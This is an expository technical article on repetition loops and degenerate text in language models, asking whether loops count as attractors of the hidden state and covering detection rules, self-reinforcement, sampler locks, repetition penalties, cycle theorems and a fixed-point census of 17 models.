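# Repetition loops and degenerate text in language models as collapse or cycles of the hidden state

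## What a repetition loop is, and what it would mean to call it an attractor

A language model continues a passage by computing how likely each possible next word is, adding one word, and repeating the computation on the longer passage. Sometimes the output settles into one sentence, which repeats until the program reaches its length limit. Researchers call this a repetition loop. It belongs to a wider class of failures called degenerate text, which also includes bland or formulaic output.

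Descriptions of these loops often borrow from the mathematics of systems that change over time. *LoopGuard* (2026), which proposes a remedy for loops, describes models as "trapped" in a self-reinforcing regime that is hard to escape. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, class repetition as a "decoding-attractor pathology", and Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, write of a "semantic attractor" that holds a model before its sentences start to repeat word for word. An attractor is, roughly, a condition that a system moves toward and returns to when disturbed. Calling a loop an attractor therefore claims much more than that the text repeats. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), who themselves study generation as motion through a space of states, warn in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* that attractors in large language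 models are generally neither well defined nor directly observable. The term needs a more precise definition before anyone can say whether a given loop is an attractor.

### How a model writes, one token at a time

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer produces a vector, typically of thousands of numbers, called the layer's hidden state at that position. Within a layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions. Each earlier token contributes a key, which the model matches against the current position, and a value, which the model weights according to that match. The software stores these keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Each new token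 adds one row of keys and one row of values to the cache in every layer.

From the last layer's hidden state at the newest position, the model computes a score $u_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then turns the scores into a choice. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score, always. The alternative is to draw at random from the probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)},$$

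where $t$ is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the better one has probability 0.73, at temperature 0.5 it has 0.88, and at 0.1 it has 0.99995, which is greedy decoding in all but name.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an exact loop. When asked to continue a news item about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, cited researchers from a Mexican university and then repeated "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/" over and over. The example used beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that tracks several candidate continuations at once and looks for the most probable one overall.

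A semantic loop repeats the content while the wording shifts. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave a small reasoning model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a contest problem about sorting twelve letters into six two-letter words. Under greedy decoding, the model wrote that the two letters "are arranged in alphabetical order", then that they "are sorted", then that "the word is always the two letters in order from A to Z", without getting any closer to the answer. It briefly left this loop, entered another that restated the goal of the problem, and ended in a third that repeated "the word is the two letters in order" nearly verbatim without end. A semantic loop can thus give way to a nearly verbatim one, and some loops fall between the two kinds. One essay on Heidegger in Du and Tanaka-Ishii's collection keeps a fixed frame and changes a single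 word each time. Dasein, Heidegger's term for human existence, is "always already historical", later "always already temporal", and later "always already authentic".

Holtzman and colleagues measured how often this happens by having GPT-2 Large, with 762 million parameters, write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each starting from the first 1 to 40 tokens of a web document. They counted a passage as repetitive if a phrase of at least two tokens occurred three or more times at its end. Greedy decoding gave 73.66% repetitive passages. Sampling from the forty most likely tokens at temperature 0.7 gave 8.86%, and sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities gave 0.22%, close to the 0.28% found in human text. All runs used the same trained model, so the decoding rule alone caused the differences between them. Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase grows more probable with each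 repetition, an effect now known as self-reinforcement.

Those numbers describe a model from 2019. According to Pipis and colleagues, looping became milder as models grew and their training examples improved, but became severe again with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Duan and colleagues tested models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. Open reasoning models looped in 15% to 62% of their responses, and the commercial model that looped least did so in about 5%.

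### Fixed points, cycles and what makes them attract

Khona and Fiete (2021) define the standard terms in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*. A dynamical system consists of variables and a complete set of rules for how they change over time. Its state is the values of the variables at one moment, its state space is the set of all possible states, and its trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through. An attractor is the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow.

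The simplest example needs one variable and one rule: replace $x$ by $0.5x + 1$. Here are two trajectories.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.938 | 1.969 |
| Start at 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.125 |

Both approach 2, which the rule maps to itself, since $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$. Such a state is called a fixed point. This one attracts because every step halves the distance to it. If the system is pushed from 2 to 2.8, it moves back toward 2 through 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1. The set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its basin. Here the basin is the entire number line, but usually it is smaller. Under the rule that squares $x$, a start at 0.9 shrinks toward 0 (0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19), whereas a start at 1.1 grows without bound, so the basin of 0 is the interval between −1 and 1.

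Not every fixed point attracts. The rule $x \to 2x - 2$ also maps 2 to itself, but a start at 2.1 gives 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, moving further from 2 at each step. Cycles can also fail to attract, which matters more for looping text. Under $x \to 4 - x$, a start at 1 gives 1, 3, 1, 3 forever. If the 1 is changed to 1.2, the sequence becomes 1.2, 2.8, 1.2, 2.8 and repeats forever without returning to the original cycle.

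A cycle that pulls in nearby trajectories is a limit cycle. Du and Tanaka-Ishii give the example of a point that circles a centre at steady speed while its distance $r$ from the centre changes at the rate $1 - r$. The point drifts outward if it starts inside the circle of radius 1 and inward if it starts outside, so its path approaches that circle. If the point is pushed off the circle, it returns, but if it is pushed forward along the circle, it stays ahead of where it would have been. Similarly, a looping model that is interrupted and then resumes the same sentence at a different word has still returned to its cycle.

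### Four candidates for the state

In the arithmetic examples, the state was a single number. In a transformer, we could track at least four quantities from token to token, and whether a loop "returns" depends on which one we choose.

The last few tokens are the most obvious choice of state, but they work only for a model that reads nothing else. Although they repeat every cycle in an exact loop by definition, they don't determine a transformer's next token, because the model draws on the whole text. The words "in the United" are likely to be followed by "Kingdom" in an article about London and by "States" in an article about Chicago. Khona and Fiete's definition requires the system to include everything that drives it, and a window of five tokens leaves most of that out.

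One could instead take the hidden state at the newest position. In the last layer, this vector alone determines the probabilities of the next token. It doesn't determine the token after that, for which the model needs the cache again. Nor can it repeat exactly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer, with probability one over the random numbers from which training starts, two different input texts never produce the same vector at their last position. During generation the text at every step is longer than at any step before, so no two steps share an input, even when the last thousand words are copies of one sentence. Billions of comparisons on six models turned up no coincidence. (The theorem is about real numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues name quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers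 to a coarser grid, as one way to manufacture exceptions.)

The theorem doesn't give a minimum distance between two such vectors, and they seem to come very close. Duan and colleagues compared the activations of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at the same token, a "But" at the start of a paragraph, across repetitions of a loop. In late repetitions, the cosine similarity, a measure of whether two vectors point the same way, reached almost 1, and the distance between the vectors fell almost to zero. This is compatible with an attractor even though the vectors never match exactly, since the trajectory in the table that starts at 0 also approaches 2 without reaching it.

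The key-value cache is the only complete candidate for the state. Du and Tanaka-Ishii treat it as the full state of generation, and under greedy decoding the cache and the newest token together determine all later text. It is also the only candidate that can never return to an earlier value. After $t$ tokens, each layer holds $t$ rows of keys and $t$ rows of values. Each repetition of a twelve-token sentence adds twelve more rows of each, so no later cache is the same size as an earlier one. Strictly speaking, then, a transformer with a growing cache has no fixed points or cycles. A weaker definition could require only that the newest rows resemble those from one repetition earlier, or that the output of attention settles down. This is plausible because attention computes a weighted average of the value rows, and an average over fifty-one copies of a sentence need not differ much from an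 average over fifty.

Last, there is the vector of log-probabilities for the next token, with one entry per vocabulary item. Du and Tanaka-Ishii combine its more than 100,000 entries into 10,000 sums to save computation, then use the resulting trajectory to estimate a correlation dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the text is still moving. The vector is convenient because using it doesn't require looking inside the model, but it is incomplete. Two unrelated sentences may both reach a point where a full stop is almost certain, which makes their probability vectors nearly identical even though the text after the full stop has nothing in common.

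So any state that recurs, exactly or nearly, determines only part of the future, because the state that fully determines it cannot recur. Part of a system can repeat while the whole does not, just as a clock's minute hand returns to the same position every hour but the date never repeats. When a study reports that a model's states repeat, readers therefore need to check which states it means.

### Three tests

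Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain circuits, whose complete state nobody can record. Khona and Fiete list the signs neuroscientists use to identify an attractor: the activity stays within a small part of the state space, returns there after a perturbation, and remains there for a long time without external input. These signs and the idea of a basin suggest three tests of whether a repetition loop is an attractor.

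The easiest test is whether states recur. If the state is the last few tokens, every verbatim loop passes. The test is more demanding for hidden states, because it requires a threshold for how close two states must be to count as a recurrence, and a comparison with ordinary text in which the same word happens to appear twice. Recurrence alone doesn't establish an attractor. Under the rule $x \to 4 - x$, every value returns after two steps, but nearby values never move closer together.

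*Does the system return after a disturbance?* One can swap a word partway through a repetition, add noise to a hidden state, or raise the temperature for twenty tokens and lower it again, and see whether the same sentence comes back. This is the most important test, but transformers complicate it. In the arithmetic example, a push from 2 to 2.8 leaves no trace once it has died away, whereas a swapped word stays in the text and its keys and values stay in the cache. Return can therefore only mean that the newest states go back to what they were while the record of the disturbance remains. Some push will move the system out of any attractor with a limited basin, so breaking a loop refutes the attractor claim only if smaller pushes break it too.

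An attractor's basin is the set of starting points from which the system ends up at that attractor. Holtzman and colleagues found that greedy decoding led into a loop from 73.66% of 5,000 openings, or about 3,700, but these need not be the same loop. A passage stuck on the name of a university and one stuck on a weather report would both count. The figure therefore shows that loops of some kind are easy to reach under greedy decoding, but it doesn't measure the basin of any one loop. To measure that, an experimenter would have to keep the loop fixed and vary what comes before it, for example by rewording the prompt.

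Randomness makes all three tests less strict. Khona and Fiete point out that noise can move a system around its attractor and eventually push it out. At temperatures well above zero, then, the reasonable question is how long a loop lasts, and a loop that ends may still have been an attractor in this looser sense.

### Deciding when a loop has begun

Researchers use quite different rules for what counts as a loop and where it starts. Pipis and colleagues classify a response as looping if some 30-token span occurs in it at least 20 times. Their rule doesn't define an onset, but the natural choice is the token that completes the twentieth occurrence. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, require the same 10-token span to occur three times, equally spaced, within 100 tokens, and they date the onset from the span's second appearance.

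In an invented example, a text tells a story about a fishing town for 120 tokens. For the next 80, it restates in various ways that the port was empty that evening, ending with a colon. From token 201 on, it repeats one sentence: "The harbour was quiet, and nobody came down to it." The sentence has twelve tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one, so copies begin at tokens 201, 213, 225 and so on.

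Under the 10-token rule, the first ten tokens of the sentence occur for the third time at tokens 225 to 234. The detector can identify a loop at token 234, and it dates the onset back to 213. Under the 30-token rule, the span that begins at token 201 must occur twenty times. If overlapping occurrences count, the twentieth runs from token 429 to 458, which puts the onset at 458, 245 tokens later for the same text. (If they don't count, the twentieth ends at 914.) If a change in the hidden states triggers an alarm at token 190, the lead time from alarm to onset is 23 tokens under the first rule and 268 under the second, so a lead time means very little unless the onset rule is also given.

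The rules can also disagree on whether a text contains a loop. If the harbour sentence had appeared five times before the story resumed, the text would count as a loop under Hiraoka and Inui's 10-token rule but not under the 30-token rule. The reverse is true of a 150-token paragraph that repeats verbatim. Three evenly spaced occurrences of a 10-token span fit into 100 tokens only if they start at most 45 tokens apart, so the 10-token rule never detects the paragraph, however often it repeats, while the 30-token rule detects it after 2,880 tokens. Each rule suits the material its group studied. Hiraoka and Inui collected loops from small models without reasoning training. Pipis and colleagues gave their reasoning models up to 30,000 tokens per answer, and in a mathematical argument of that length a short expression can recur ten times for good reasons.

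When they checked this by loosening the rule to a 10-token span occurring 10 times, the looping rate of QwQ-32B under greedy decoding rose from 4% to 49%. They inspected the additional cases across the models they compared and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as an algebraic term that the solution needed repeatedly. The looser rule also changes which model looks worse, since OpenThinker3-1.5B loops less than the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen under the strict rule (30% against 49%) but more under the loose one (84% against 74%). Requiring 60 occurrences instead of 20 under the strict rule lowered the rate for the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen from 37% to 22%, presumably in part because some outputs reached the length limit before the sixtieth copy.

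Neither rule detects anything in tokens 121 to 200 of the harbour text, where the wording still varies but the content no longer changes. If that stretch counts as a semantic loop, the alarm at token 190 came 69 tokens late.

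## A repeated sentence that grows more probable with each copy

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) experimentally tested the self-reinforcement that Holtzman and colleagues had noticed. Most later accounts of why loops persist start from that experiment.

### Pasting in the copies

Xu and colleagues took a sentence, appended up to 100 copies of it, fed the whole text to a model and recorded the probability of every token. With the sentence "I love oranges", for instance, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". The model was a transformer with 750 million parameters, trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 nonsense strings made by drawing tokens at random.

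For each copy, they computed the average token probability, the share of tokens that had become more probable than in the original sentence, and the share that had also become the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would select. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, even in the nonsense strings. All three measures rose with further copies and then levelled off. They rose faster and ended higher for sentences with a higher initial probability. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, so its output is especially prone to self-reinforcement.

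The same curve appears in loops that models produce by themselves. *Improving Diversity of Neural Text Generation via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2021) examined GPT-2 Small's continuations of Byron's line "She walks in beauty". In samples that looped, the probability of each repeated word rose close to 1 after a few repetitions, and the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, fell close to 0.

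Further training can reverse this rise in a transformer. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, with a target that halved a token's probability from one copy to the next. The probability then fell with each copy, and the share of duplicate sentences in greedy output dropped from 14.5% to 2.85%. When the training examples were only 150 tokens long, the probabilities fell at first but slowly rose again in longer texts. Xu and colleagues did not identify what inside the network produces the original rise. Later work attributes it to attention, specifically to induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

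*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on a Llama model that had been pruned, or made smaller by removing parts. Pruning makes loops more common. Under greedy decoding, the unpruned model produced repetitive text in 26.6% of cases and the pruned versions in about 63%. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences, used the first of each pair as an opening and repeated the second ten times. After conventional retraining, the average probability of continuing the repetition quickly reached a high plateau. The paper's two training methods made the rise later and smaller.

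Speech models show a similar effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a test on two models that listen and talk at the same time. The experimenters inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. The more times they had inserted the word, the more often the model said it.

### How long a loop lasts

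A rising probability isn't enough to determine how long a loop will last, because one unlikely token anywhere in the sentence can end it. Chen and Wang (2026) worked out how the two are related in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*. They label each moment in a loop with a pair $(n, l)$, where $n$ is the number of complete copies in the text and $l$ is the position in the next copy of the token the model is about to produce. As long as the loop continues, this pair determines the entire text and therefore the key-value cache, so it identifies the complete state.

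Let $q_{n,l}$ be the probability that the sampler emits the loop's next token, after temperature and any other adjustments. For a sentence of $L$ tokens, the probability of completing one more copy is

$$Q_n = q_{n,1}\, q_{n,2} \cdots q_{n,L},$$

and the probability that a loop with $k$ copies lasts for at least $m$ more is $Q_k\, Q_{k+1} \cdots Q_{k+m-1}$. All of these numbers can be computed by feeding the repeated text to the model once. If $Q$ stays constant, the average number of further complete copies is $Q/(1-Q)$. For a 20-token sentence whose tokens are all equally probable, this gives:

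| Probability of each token | Probability of one more copy | Average further copies | In tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 50 | 990 |
| 0.9999 | 0.998 | 500 | 9,990 |

The probabilities in the three rows would look almost identical on a graph, but the loop in the first row ends within a paragraph, while the loop in the third fills a long document. Self-reinforcement moves a loop down the table as it runs, so the loop is easiest to escape during its first few copies.

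Chen and Wang call a state *locked* if $q_{n,l}$ is exactly 1. A copy is locked if all its tokens are. They distinguish three easily confused claims about escape. The first is that a position is not locked, which means only that the sampler could choose a different token there. The second is that there is no permanent lock, which means that however many copies have gone by, some later copy will not be locked. A loop locked from its tenth copy to its eightieth could still satisfy this. The third and strongest is that the loop ends almost surely, which means that the probability of it continuing forever is zero.

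The last two differ because exits can become rare too quickly. Suppose that after $n$ copies the chance of leaving during the next one is $1/(n+1)$. Starting from one copy, the chance of lasting through $N$ more is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \cdots \times \frac{N}{N+1} = \frac{1}{N+1},$$

which shrinks to zero, so the loop ends almost surely. If the chance of leaving is $1/(n+1)^2$ instead, every copy still has an exit, but the product $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{8}{9} \times \frac{15}{16} \times \cdots$ approaches one half. Half of these loops would never end, although none of them is ever locked.

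### How a sampler removes the exit

Sampling from the model's full set of probabilities never locks it into a loop, because every token keeps some chance of being chosen. But most samplers used in practice discard unlikely tokens first. Top-p sampling, a common method, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and draws from that group.

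Suppose the top-p threshold is 0.9, the loop token has probability 0.89, and its strongest rival has 0.06. The loop token alone falls short of the threshold, so the sampler keeps both tokens and draws the rival with probability 0.06/0.95, or 6.3%. If every other token in the sentence were certain, the loop would last about 15 more copies on average. If the loop token's probability rises to 0.9, it reaches the threshold by itself, so the sampler discards every rival and the chance of escape at that position drops to zero. A temperature below 1 can make this happen sooner. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a raw probability of 0.823 is enough.

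Chen and Wang gave eleven instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, up to 200 copies of English and Chinese sentences and some hand-written items such as list entries and code. Depending on the model, half of the sentences had a probability of at least 0.9 at every position after 5 to 71 copies. Under top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of a model's test items were locked into repetition throughout the last ten copies measured. Without truncation, none were locked, and the typical chance of leaving the loop during one copy, after 200 copies, was about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B but only about 0.016% in Qwen3-8B. At those rates, the first model would produce around nine more copies and the second more than 6,000.

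So a loop can continue past any practical length limit without being locked. When Qwen3-4B wrote structured output such as tables and JSON records at temperature 0.6, 53 of 360 texts looped until the 3,000-token limit even with truncation off. With the developers' recommended settings, which include truncation, 59 did.

### Penalties and their limits

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Its ability to undo a lock depends on whether the penalty keeps growing. A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however often a token has occurred, so it only raises the probability needed for a lock, from 0.9 to about 0.96 for a penalty of 1 and to about 0.995 for a penalty of 3. Repetition pushes many tokens above even 0.995. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the items locked. A frequency penalty grows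 with each occurrence, and when Chen and Wang counted occurrences over the whole text, no item was still locked at the end. When they counted only over the last 64 tokens, the penalty stopped growing, and most items stayed locked in the same ten models.

The DRY sampler, described in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), is more selective and penalizes a token only if it would extend a word-for-word match with earlier text. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match, from 1.4 for three tokens to about 70 for ten with the default settings. Newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks interrupt the match so that lists and dialogue can reuse their formatting. In tests on three models, DRY reduced by 47% the rate at which tokens extended a repeated span of four or more tokens. A control that changed the scores equally often, but without looking for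 matches, had almost no effect.

Chen and Wang found that the interruptions let some loops continue. In a loop made of short quoted fields, the match keeps restarting, so the penalty can't grow however many times the record repeats. They showed this by inserting a colon into repeated text at regular intervals. Of the items that had locked under top-p, 61% stayed locked under DRY with a colon after every six tokens, and 0.2% with a colon after every eight. When six models wrote freely, 199 loops occurred despite DRY, and none contained an uninterrupted run of more than seven tokens.

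Their solution is a second penalty that grows with the number of earlier copies, regardless of the interruptions. Adding it to DRY reduced the number of loops in 1,800 structured outputs from 167 to 34, and the number of loops that reached the length limit from 150 to zero. In mathematics, where derivations have to repeat expressions, DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 points on the two models they tested. Weidmann and colleagues had found no such loss in a 70-billion-parameter model. With the new penalty alone, accuracy returned to normal and one of the 1,800 outputs looped to the limit.

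Blocking an exact loop doesn't always restore varied text. Adding the second penalty made repetitive outputs rarer overall, but the share of Qwen3-4B outputs with no exact loop and mostly near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%. In tasks that required copying a fixed note into every record, models inserted extra spaces, so the copies no longer matched exactly. These results are a poor test of whether something might draw the text back toward repetition, because the penalty stays on instead of being applied briefly and then removed.

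### Hidden states unlike those of ordinary text

These measurements all concern output probabilities. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, examined GPT-2's hidden states to test an older explanation for bad output. A model trains on text written by people, but during generation it continues text it has produced itself. An early mistake could therefore put it in a state it never encountered in training, where it makes further mistakes. Researchers call this exposure bias, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) describes an active debate over how much it affects generated text.

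Chiang and Chen gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of web documents and had it continue the text. Greedy decoding led to loops in about 93% of cases, while each sampling method did so in fewer than 1%. For each hidden state, they counted how many states from real documents lay within a fixed radius, comparing only states from the same layer and nearly the same position in the text. A low count means the state is unlike those of ordinary text. As a check, they shuffled the words of real documents, which should produce abnormal states. The counts were reliably low for shuffled text only in the middle layers and only with a large radius.

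Under greedy decoding, the count fell steeply as the text went on, whereas under sampling it stayed close to that of real text. Chiang and Chen then aligned the texts where the second copy begins, to see how the count changed around the start of the loop. About ten tokens before that point, the generated states already had fewer real neighbours than the states of the true continuation. The count then kept falling when the reference documents came from outside GPT-2's training data, but when they came from the training data, it first rose sharply and only later fell below normal. Chiang and Chen suggest that during this rise the model may process its own unnatural text as if it had appeared in training.

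They conclude that exposure bias is probably part of the cause. Their data show that the internal change begins before the second copy, but ten tokens before the second copy is often still inside the first, so the model may already have written most of the sentence it is about to repeat. Another of their experiments suggests that a prior mistake isn't necessary. They placed one to three copies of a real article's opening sentence after an unrelated passage. The overlap between the sentence and GPT-2's continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 after one copy to 0.33 after two and 0.49 after three. For sentences taken from actual loops, it rose from 0.45 to 0.89.

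### Why this isn't yet an attractor

Chiang and Chen's neighbour counts measure how far the states are from ordinary text. An attractor requires the states to be close to each other, or at least to get closer with each copy. A trajectory that moves away from ordinary text forever, such as the one the rule $x \to 2x - 2$ produces from a start of 2.1, would also lose its neighbours.

Nor does a probability that levels off imply a hidden state that settles down. Consider a program that counts the copies so far and repeats the sentence with probability $n/(n+1)$. Its curve looks much like the ones that Xu and colleagues measured, but its only internal state is a counter that goes 1, 2, 3 and never returns or converges. Real models may be somewhere in between. Chen and Wang tracked the log-odds of the loop token, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, which still reveal changes when the probability is too close to 1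 to show them. In most models the typical log-odds were still rising slowly late in the 200 copies. Since these values are computed from the last layer's hidden state, that state seems to be still changing long after the probability has flattened out. (Part of the late rise could have another cause, as only the shorter sentences fit into the context 200 times.)

Locks aren't evidence of attraction either. A loop can be locked under top-p and open under plain sampling, even though the text and hidden states along it are the same in both cases. A lock means that the text can't leave the loop by itself, but it doesn't show where the text would go if someone changed a word. Similarly, the cycle 1, 3, 1, 3 under $x \to 4 - x$ continues forever without attracting anything.

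In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability in two places. Directly after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. After a full stop and the start of a new sentence, it rose at first and then fell as the copies accumulated, in all 13 models tested. In Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 0.22 after three copies to 0.07 after thirty. The copies are in the context in both cases, so they can make the noun very likely as the next word in the loop but much less likely a clause later. They still had some effect in the new sentence, since the noun's probability there dropped below 0.001 in the four models for which Wang also removed the copies.

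Lee and colleagues came closer to a push and release. They found where each looping text first began to repeat, replaced two tokens there with likely alternatives, and let the model continue. Under sampling, the share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but new random draws alone would have stopped some of those texts from looping. Greedy decoding has no such randomness, and the share still fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Changing two tokens therefore removed about three in five of the greedy loops, which Lee and colleagues interpret as steering the text away from a "repetitive basin". However, they made the change at the start of the loop, before many copies had built up. About two in five texts still became repetitive, and because the measure counts any dominant phrase, it doesn't show whether they returned to the original sentence or entered a new loop.

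## Fixed points and cycles when the model sees only a short window of text

A transformer's full state cannot recur if its cache grows with every token. But if the model reads only the last $T$ tokens and the software discards everything earlier, those $T$ tokens determine all later text under greedy decoding. The complete state can then repeat, and a short proof shows that it eventually must.

### Why a bounded window guarantees a cycle

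Using control theory, Pakniyat (2026) proves that generated text must eventually repeat if the weights stay fixed and ties between tokens always resolve the same way. Under these conditions, each state, defined as the text in the window, has exactly one successor. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a window of up to $T$ tokens, there are $V + V^2 + \dots + V^T$ possible states. By the pigeonhole principle, a text that runs for more steps than that must return to an earlier state. The same sequence of states then follows again, so the text repeats forever.

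With 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of states is about $50{,}000^{1000}$, or $10^{4699}$. A machine that had written a trillion tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than $10^{30}$ tokens. The number of states limits how long deterministic output can run before it repeats, and this bound is hard to improve without knowing more about the model. For example, with two tokens, a and b, and a window of two, a rule could write b after "aa" and "ab" and a after "bb" and "ba". The output, "aabbaabb...", passes through all four full windows before it repeats. A rule that passes through every full window in this way exists for every vocabulary and window size.

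The theorem therefore allows a model to write varied prose for longer than anyone will ever read before it cycles. Pakniyat calls looping under greedy decoding "a direct consequence" of deterministic rules on finite state spaces. That is right about the eventual cycle, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 gets stuck within a paragraph. No state can recur before the window is full, and the passages that Holtzman and colleagues collected were far shorter than GPT-2's 1,024-token window.

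The theorem also does not imply that a cycle attracts other windows. In the "aabb" example, every full window is already on the cycle, so there are no other full windows that could lead into it.

A related theorem does not require a short window. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied the original transformer design, in which one half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the output. They proved that the output either stops or ends in a cycle in which no token occurs more than once. The proof relies on limited numerical precision. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so adding a small number to a large sum can leave the sum unchanged, and beyond some count further copies of a token make no difference. They show that the earlier output affects the next token only through a finite list of yes-or-no facts, each about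 whether some earlier token had a certain property. Once such a fact becomes true, it stays true, so the list eventually stops changing. From then on, the next token depends only on the one before it. Each token is therefore always followed by the same token, so a cycle cannot contain the same token twice.

The theorem assumes a deterministic choice of token, a single number format for all calculations, and no positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's position in the text. Current models use positional information. Ahvonen and colleagues note that decoder-only models, the kind behind GPT-2 and its successors, are also eventually periodic by a similar argument. But the rule that each token appears only once per cycle doesn't describe real loops. The sentence OpenThinker-3 got stuck on, "the word is the two letters in order", contains "the" twice.

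### A census of 17 models

How soon a trained model reaches a cycle, and which one, has to be measured. A window of two tokens makes this cheap. In September 2026, Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, applied the rule

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x\, p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

to 17 pretrained models. The model reads two tokens and writes its top choice, then reads the second token together with the new one, and so on. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens. A trajectory reaches a fixed point when it arrives at a token that the model writes again after two copies of it.

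The main measurement is the fixed-point fraction $\phi$, the share of the 96 starts that end in a fixed point. The modal share is the share of starts that end at the most common final token, whether or not the trajectory would stay there. The models fall into four classes based on thresholds for these two measurements, which Vera Zúñiga set before seeing the data.

| Class | Fixed-point fraction | Modal share |
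|---|---|---|
| Funnel | at least 0.30 | at least 0.30 |
| Fragmented | at least 0.30 | below 0.20 |
| None | at most 0.10 | any |
| Borderline | everything else | |

Eight of the 17 models were funnels, with fractions from 0.328 to 1.000. They came from seven model families and five training corpora. All 17 models stayed in their original classes with a second set of random starts, although the most common final token changed for two models.

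The label "none" can be misleading because $\phi$ counts only cycles of length one. By the pigeonhole argument, every trajectory of this map eventually ends in a cycle, but a model that alternated between two words forever would still be labeled "none".

The census comes closer than the theorems to testing for attraction because it measures basins, the sets of starts that lead to each fixed point or cycle. In a funnel, a large share of unrelated starts lead to one fixed point. But the census can't show the effect of a small change, because a token can't be changed slightly. Testing that requires a version of the map that acts on continuous vectors.

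### Arriving at the newline and staying there

The clearest comparison is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two families of transformers that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same public collection of text, the Pile.

| Model | Parameters | Fixed-point fraction | Modal share | Most common endpoint | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 0.802 | 0.792 | newline | funnel |
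| Pythia | 160 million | 0.432 | 0.432 | newline | funnel |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.458 | 0.453 | newline | funnel |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.365 | 0.406 | newline | funnel |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.052 | 0.464 | "side" | none |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.000 | 0.536 | newline | none |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.036 | 0.594 | newline | none |

Both families stay in the same class across a wide range of sizes. Six of the seven models also have the same main endpoint, the newline character. The largest GPT-Neo ends there from 59% of its starts, more often than three of the four Pythias, but hardly any of its trajectories stay. A newline leads to another newline in Pythia, but in GPT-Neo it leads to something else, and the trajectories presumably return to it as part of a longer cycle. Vera Zúñiga therefore treats $\phi$ as roughly the share of starts that arrive at the main endpoint,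 multiplied by a factor near 1 if that endpoint leads back to itself and near 0 if it doesn't.

Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training corpus determines where the trajectory ends up and that something in the weights determines whether it stays there. The claim about the corpus looks shaky, because models trained on the same corpus end at different tokens. The census also covers RWKV and Mamba models trained on the Pile, which are recurrent networks with a fixed-size memory instead of a growing cache. One RWKV model ends mostly at the newline and the other at "time", while the two Mamba models end at "first" and "The". Seven of the eleven Pile-trained models in these comparisons end at the newline, and four of those seven are Pythia models.

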